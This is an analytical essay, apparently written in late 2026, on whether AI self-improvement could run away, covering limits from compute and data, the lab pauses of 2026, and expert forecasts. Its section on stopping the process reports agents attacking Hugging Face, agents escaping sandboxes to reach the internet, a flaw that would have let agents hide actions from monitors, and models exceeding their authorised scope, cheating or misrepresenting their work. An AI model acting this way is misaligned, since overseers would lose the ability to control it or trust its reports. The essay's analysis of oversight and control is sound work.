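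Money may also limit expansion. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are already deploying more capital, relative to the size of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Rapid growth in spending can't last long unless AI makes the economy much larger. A budget that starts at 1% of a country's output and triples each year reaches 27% after three years and 81% after four. Falling chip prices would let computing power grow somewhat faster than spending, but they wouldn't remove the limit.

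AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown much faster. But the investors who fund most of the expansion are betting on economic effects that are mostly still to come. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If investors came to share those modest expectations, spending could slow long before chips or power ran out. However, the survey is weak evidence about the laboratories' own revenue, because that can keep growing for some time while AI's effect on the average firm is small.

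### How far the stock of human text still matters

The supply of human-written text grows much more slowly than computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use about ten times the text. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the ideal amount of text roughly doubles every year. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress.

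The limited supply of text matters less now that models can also learn by attempting problems and having their answers checked. Better algorithms can help too. According to a study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, most past improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of text need not hold back progress.

The shortage matters more in fields where checking is slow or expensive. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where progress may depend on real-world feedback. They add that people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that already outperforms them. A lack of text might therefore keep the loop from reaching superintelligence in the usual broad sense, even if the loop continues.

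Nathan Lambert thinks the harder problem is finding the right data. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a reply to *AI 2027*, he calls data research the foundation of progress in algorithms. He recalls that when he helped develop an open model called Tülu 3, a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no simple score would have led to. If he is right, progress may be limited by people's intuition about which data to use before it is limited by the amount of data.

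### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In the Interconnects essay that introduced the term "lossy self-improvement", Lambert argues more broadly that models will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep the loop from running away. He names three sources of friction: the narrow range of research that AI can automate, the falling value of extra agents, and competition for resources inside companies. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

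He illustrates the falling value of agents with a researcher who gives three or four of them separate tasks and gains a lot. Some people could direct 30 or 40 agents well, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas. Lambert compares the result to Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to find the benefit of running a program on many processors. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n agents,

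speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90% of the work can be split among agents running in parallel, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 finish it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast.

A chip used for research can't serve customers, so executives have to choose between the two. Lambert doubts that they will give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute while it is so scarce. He also proposes a test in Interconnects. If research had a runaway payoff, every company would move chips from customers to research, so a fall in research's share of chips would count against an intelligence explosion. That evidence would be weak, though, because a company also needs customers to pay for its next data centre.

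The best reply to Lambert is that a feedback loop can run away despite large losses to friction. Suppose each unit of progress would lead to 1.6 more units without friction, and friction wastes 30% of them. Feedback strength is then 1.12, still above the threshold of 1. If the frictionless figure were 1.3, the same losses would reduce it to 0.91 and the loop would fade. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't estimate their size, so his argument doesn't establish which case is closer to the truth.

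Estimates of r based on past research already include a good deal of friction, because human researchers also duplicate one another's work, compete for budgets and struggle with complexity. Chan and colleagues don't address Lambert directly, but they consider similar obstacles and conclude that AI could plausibly overcome them. They cite a model in which research on both software and hardware sets off an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate, provided automation advances quickly enough.

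This reply is a persuasive answer to the claim that friction makes a runaway impossible, but it doesn't show that a runaway is likely. Friction may get much worse when a laboratory goes from thousands of researchers to millions of agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these growth models only where growth was a few per cent a year, and that the models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour.

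In his reply to *AI 2027*, Lambert predicted that people and AI would do research together. METR has since supported this by finding that AI mainly assists Anthropic's staff. Lambert also thought progress depended too closely on growing compute for AI to create a self-fulfilling loop. That view is weaker now because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, although experiment compute may have contributed a lot.

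### Slowing a loop or preventing one

Some limits, such as long training runs and slow construction, only make each round of the loop take longer. Suppose each new model brings a gain 1.2 times as large as the last. With a new model every three months, the gains grow 4.3-fold in two years. If late chip deliveries stretch the wait to six months, the gains only double in that time, but the loop still sustains itself.

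If σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, each increase in AI labour would bring a smaller increase in research. A shortage of experiment compute would then not only slow the loop but eventually push feedback strength below the threshold. The same would happen if algorithms improved only when computing power grew.

In the worst case for a software loop, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportion, but progress would still continue while the chip supply kept growing. If the supply kept rising 3.3-fold a year, research effort could rise just as fast, slightly more than the threefold growth Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years. AI progress limited by chips could therefore look much like the fast, steady progress of the recent past. If AI also earned the money for more chips and helped to design and make them, the chip shortage would slow the wider loop without preventing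 it. The pace would then depend on how quickly people and machines could build factories and power stations.

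## Whether the process can be stopped

A chain reaction could be unstoppable in two ways. AI systems might keep building their successors despite their operators' attempts to shut them down, or people might keep building AI because no company or country is willing to stop while its rivals continue. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, since a laboratory may be able to switch off a training run at any moment but be unwilling to do so.

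### What people still supply

In late 2026, each pass around the self-improvement loop depends on people for at least five things:

| What the loop needs | What AI already does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Helps to design them | Run the mines, factories and firms that make them, and decide who can buy them |
| Electricity | Helps to schedule work in data centres | Build and run the power stations, and can cut the supply |
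| Money | Earns revenue | Invest, buy the products and set the budgets |
| Approval of training runs | Monitors runs well and launches some of them | Decide whether to train a frontier model |
| Research goals | Leads part of the research under supervision | Choose which problems matter and which results to trust |

AI is closest to taking over the choice of research goals, though Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at it. Anthropic also says its engineers still have to give Claude a goal but no longer a method. The physical supply chain is furthest from automation, because automating it would require robots as well as software.

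AI agents need no new abilities to start frontier training runs without human approval. They need only permission, which a laboratory could grant tomorrow and withdraw just as quickly. So even if AI did all of the research, people could still stop the loop, provided they controlled the data centres and realised in time that they should stop it.

They would also need controls that work, and in 2026 OpenAI's sometimes failed. In July, a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents test its defences, and some escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it found no route that agents could easily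 use while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

These incidents are good evidence that agents can escape the environments meant to contain them, but much weaker evidence that models can train their successors without people, because an escaped model would still need an enormous number of chips to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet by infecting its computers. That would give the agents computing power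 that no laboratory could switch off. But training a frontier model takes many chips with very fast connections between them. A scattered network of hijacked computers would be a poor substitute, so for now people can still stop the technical process.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work several times during the year:

| Step | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
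| OpenAI pauses the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (August) | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until August 28 | OpenAI shifted resources to safety and restarted |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier reinforcement learning environments (August) | Several weeks | METR's assessment, which ran to late October, still found a doubled pace of progress |
| OpenAI pauses training and most other work with its most capable models (September 20) | 11 days | OpenAI blocked internet access, fixed the flaws its agents had found and restarted on October 1 |
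| OpenAI drops the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Permanent | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | The delay was still in force in early December |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment. Reuters reported that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By contrast, Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's November delay, and he presents it as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

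These steps count against the strongest version of the claim that no company can leave the race, since two of the leading companies stopped important work without a legal order. But OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

But the pauses were short and limited. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. OpenAI fixed the security of its systems before restarting in October, but didn't address the speed of progress. Anthropic is continuing smaller research runs during its delay, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time, though the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). Six weeks is also much shorter than the extra year or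 two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk if it came before models reach critical capabilities.

There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Anthropic paused some of its training environments in the same summer as OpenAI, but it had also had its own incidents. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and three of its unreleased models finished training between July and October. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Companies have little reason to slow down when they can't tell whether their rivals have done so.

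### Anthropic's promises and its pace

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic thus comes close to accepting that a company that isn't well ahead can't stop the competition. If every leading laboratory adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause.

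Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress on September 12, while METR was examining Anthropic's data. METR found that progress had doubled in speed, which is awkward for him but doesn't show that Anthropic ignored his advice. Most of METR's data came from before the essay, and Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training. METR's more troubling finding, quoted by ETV Bharat, is that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anyone relying on that report to judge whether Anthropic needed to slow down would have underestimated how fast it was progressing.

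Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is absurdly short. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that a rapid loop would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

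Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait longer, initially for 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. In the growth models, a fixed wait slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. Adding 90 days makes a six-month generation 1.5 times as long and a one-month generation four times as long. A minimum generation time would also rule out the vertical asymptote that Ord analysed, although feedback strength could still exceed the threshold. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep doing research during the wait.

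### What a joint slowdown would require

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Cheating would be tempting, because a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Governments have solved similar problems before, for example in the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that those arrangements took decades to build.

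Proposals for joint pauses predate the events of 2026. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, with a failed test triggering a pause.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the US think tank IFP. Amodei's essays took their theme from the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that pacing means controlling when developers reach a given level of capability, so it covers anything from a modest delay to a long halt.

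Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that restricts both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. A limit on scale alone would gradually stop working as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train a model with nine times the effective computing power after two years without exceeding the limit. But restrictions on research are harder to check than restrictions on big data centres, because an experiment can be small and look like any other computing job.

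Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This accounts for better algorithms, but it requires a reliable measure of capability. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Measuring text prediction alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

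A slowdown among US companies could rely on outside evaluators with the same access as employees, which Amodei calls the key to verifying any commitment. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the access they have given so far falls short, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic cut material from METR's report for the same reason. Evaluators verifying a slowdown would need to see this intellectual property, but they could report whether a company was complying without publishing it.

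### What governments have done

Companies can't arrange all of this themselves. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Critics also suspect the leading companies' motives. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) cites critics who say a slowdown could entrench the largest laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. That is a reason to let someone other than the leading laboratories write the rules, but a weak argument against a slowdown that applies only to the frontier.

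President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. That month, he and six technology companies signed an accord that supports measures such as outside evaluators, but it is voluntary. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

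Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of what they call "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The countries had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). These would be useful first steps, but neither limits training or lets one country check what the other is doing. IFP recommends using the talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.

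The United States could start limiting AI development without China. The AI Futures Project argues that domestic limits would slow Chinese companies too, because the US models available to them would be less capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to pausing alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause may be possible even if no country can stop competing on its own.

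### Stopping a faster loop

The pauses of 2026 show that a single company can choose to stop for days or weeks, with a setback it can bear. That setback depends on how fast everyone else is moving. When time horizons double every four months, a rival that carries on during an 11-day pause increases the length of task its models can handle by about 7%. If progress were ten times as fast, the increase would be almost 90%. A company would be far less willing to fall that far behind, although a laboratory already well ahead might find it easier to stop, since a faster loop could also give it a much bigger lead.

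People would also have less time to notice that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended. METR published its findings about Anthropic's acceleration roughly a year after the acceleration began. If a loop fitted a year of progress into five weeks, as Chan and colleagues think possible, a laboratory would make about ten more years of progress during an outside assessment that took a year.

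None of the pauses tested whether people could stop a loop moving at that speed. Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They want governments to monitor the automation of AI research and to create ways to pause it before they are needed.

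## What experts and forecasters expect

Measurements cover only parts of the self-improvement loop, so predicting where it is heading also takes judgement. Surveys collect such judgements from many people, but most are about when AI will match people rather than whether runaway progress will occur. The main surveys also predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

### What the surveys asked

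*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one of the most recent surveys, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between April 20 and May 11. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of agreement of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

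These dates are a poor guide to when a self-improvement loop could start because the institute's definition of AGI is demanding. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A laboratory could automate AI research years before any system met that standard in law, accounting and architecture.

The panel also answered a question closer to superintelligence, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans, 24% to agriculture, and 35% to electricity, the outcome they considered most likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round designed around the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. Its questions covered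 AI's use in AI research and the leading companies' hiring, valuations and data centres, which can indicate that the feedback loop is strengthening but don't measure the explosion itself.

Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports forecasts made in 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. When asked about all occupations becoming fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they didn't reach 50% until 2116.

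In 2025, experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best described the state of AI. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability, then corrected it after readers objected. The two are different because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario may think it has almost no chance of being the most popular choice.

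### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues directly address a possible intelligence explosion. The co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Chan and colleagues report that research staff at the leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all of their coding. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, though to very different degrees. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

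They expect much more automation within a few years and want governments to take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. Extrapolating METR's time horizons, they tentatively suggest that AI will complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That date doesn't depend on the fast doubling time they use. If the time horizon was 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and then doubled only every seven months, it would still reach 320 hours, or two working months, by June 2028. Their assumption that benchmark tasks represent real projects is weaker than their assumption about the doubling time.

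On the strength of the loop, Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They take this from Cunningham and colleagues, so it is not a second estimate. They then consider what might hold the loop back:

| Possible obstacle | Their judgement | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Probably not enough to prevent an explosion | The value of r when computing power stays fixed |
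| Experiments need chips | Mixed evidence | Whether experiments must grow along with frontier models |
| Training data run short | Varies by field | How widely learning from checkable answers will work |
| Some tasks resist automation | Need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough | Which tasks these are and how much they slow research |
| Training runs take months | Workarounds exist | How far the workarounds can go |

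The central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, make the judgement in the first row look more secure than it is. The 90% intervals for the three areas of research are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the first two include values at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues argue that the possibility of an intelligence explosion is serious enough to prepare for, but they do not estimate its probability. Their argument could hold even if the probability were fairly small. They also acknowledge that AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, and that physical experiments and supply chains may slow even generally superhuman systems.

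The paper's signatories may not all expect the same timetable. In June, Geoffrey Hinton told Fortune (2026) that AI would match Albert Einstein within about 20 years, but "maybe not in the next few years".

### AI Futures' changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. The dates given by its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, have moved a long way in both directions:

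| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

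Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast past 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario kept its date because he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the scenario's model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed part of that change after METR's time horizons grew faster than they had expected.

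The latest revision is the largest relative to the time it covers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's report as showing that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their model gave that outcome less than a 4% chance, even under its most aggressive assumptions. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

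They support this with several extrapolations, most of which reach the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line. That line reaches the milestone in July or September 2027 without further acceleration, so the forecast doesn't require a runaway loop before then.

The extrapolations agree partly because they share inputs, mainly METR's assessment and Anthropic's own figures. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the old model's simulated futures that match METR's result. Those futures were very unlikely under the model, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it had been wrong. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, and AI had caused 80% of the increase, AI would account for a 1.24-fold speedup, and much of the reason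 for the revision would disappear.

Other forecasters have reacted differently to the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Based on data about real work at OpenAI and Google, Naam thinks the forecasts are becoming less realistic.

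### Doubts about the design and doubts about the loop

The best-known survey result on the sceptical side comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported in March 2025 that 76% of 475 researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a Brookings commentary, lists the weaknesses in current AI behind this view, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory and interaction with the physical world.

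The question covers only scaling, but the laboratories also change their training methods. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AI to help find the missing method next year. The survey also predates most of the progress in AI agents. Planning over long tasks has since improved greatly, while learning on the job remains weak, so some of the researchers' reasons hold up better now than others.

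Yann LeCun's main objection is to learning from language. In a 2023 paper quoted by Brookings, he and Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", and that machines need to learn from the world that the words describe. This is an argument about training data more than about the transformer, which can also process images and actions. It is strong for robotics and much of science, but weaker for AI research, where an agent can run an experiment on a computer and learn from the result. LeCun did not co-write the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

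Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic reasoning, in which a program manipulates explicit rules and facts. Models that write and run code already do some of this, and he credits such tools with much of the recent progress. If he is right, a pure transformer may well be a dead end, but the combined systems could still drive a self-improvement loop.

Jack Clark's forecast depends on the loop in which AI helps build better AI. In May, The Decoder reported that he gave a 30% chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement by 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The Anthropic document he co-wrote argues that AI could take over most of that work without having ideas as original as the transformer. AI Futures, Naam, and Chan and colleagues also base their arguments on the speed of research. Evidence that transformers have a low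 ceiling would undermine Clark's and AI Futures' arguments, but more evidence of a faster loop would not answer LeCun's.

### Forecasts that progress overtook

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on specific tests of ability. AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

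Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the institute's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the following September, and in November Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Mathematicians still need to confirm the second claim, but the first alone came very early relative to the panel's forecast.

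The median expert on the spring 2026 panel expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the panel was still answering, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The panel's longer-term forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. That implies the time horizon would double about every two years from 1.5 hours, but the actual pace was closer to one doubling every four months.

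Sceptical commentators have made the same mistake. In July 2025, Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. By August 2026, agents were repairing servers and running hundreds of experiments on their own, though they still handled open questions badly.

### Forecasts of rapid change that came late

Predictions of a complete transformation have usually been too early. In 1965, I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but they did not have it by 2023. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would be able to do longer tasks by now than it can.

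The two kinds of error are compatible because a benchmark is a fixed target that developers can work towards, while a transformation needs many abilities together, including those nobody has learned to measure. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a set of forecasts for 2025 that was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The panel's record of underestimating benchmark progress is therefore a good reason to expect AI to pass the next test earlier than forecast, but a much weaker reason to expect superintelligence sooner by the same amount.

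### Agreement among laboratory leaders

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading AI developers believed the singularity had arrived, meaning the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That definition requires only that AI speed up AI research, not that the process can sustain itself. Murphy and colleagues had earlier found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about superintelligence.

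Several leaders saying the same thing adds less than it seems to, because they are likely to be wrong together. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n opinions is as reliable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten leaders count for 1.8 independent opinions, and a thousand would still count for less than two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but there are good reasons to think it is high. The leaders cite the same benchmarks and growth models, people who expect superintelligence are more likely to join these companies, and all of them need investors to pay for more chips. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the week Mowshowitz's *AI #195* came out.

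The September paper has a milder form of the same problem. Its authors include Clark, Davidson and Anton Korinek, and its evidence includes figures from an Anthropic document that Clark co-wrote and a growth model that Davidson and Korinek helped develop. Most of the other authors work outside the companies, and their endorsement shows that the argument persuades people with less to gain from it. However, they are judging largely the same evidence.

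Laboratory leaders see unreleased models months before outsiders do. Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR's visit to Anthropic before believing the company's claims about its own speed. The visit mattered because METR's staff had no shares to sell and changed their minds after seeing the data. Christiano's change of view is informative for a similar reason. He had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That was two months before METR published its report, so the report can't have changed his mind, although he may have known some of the same facts.
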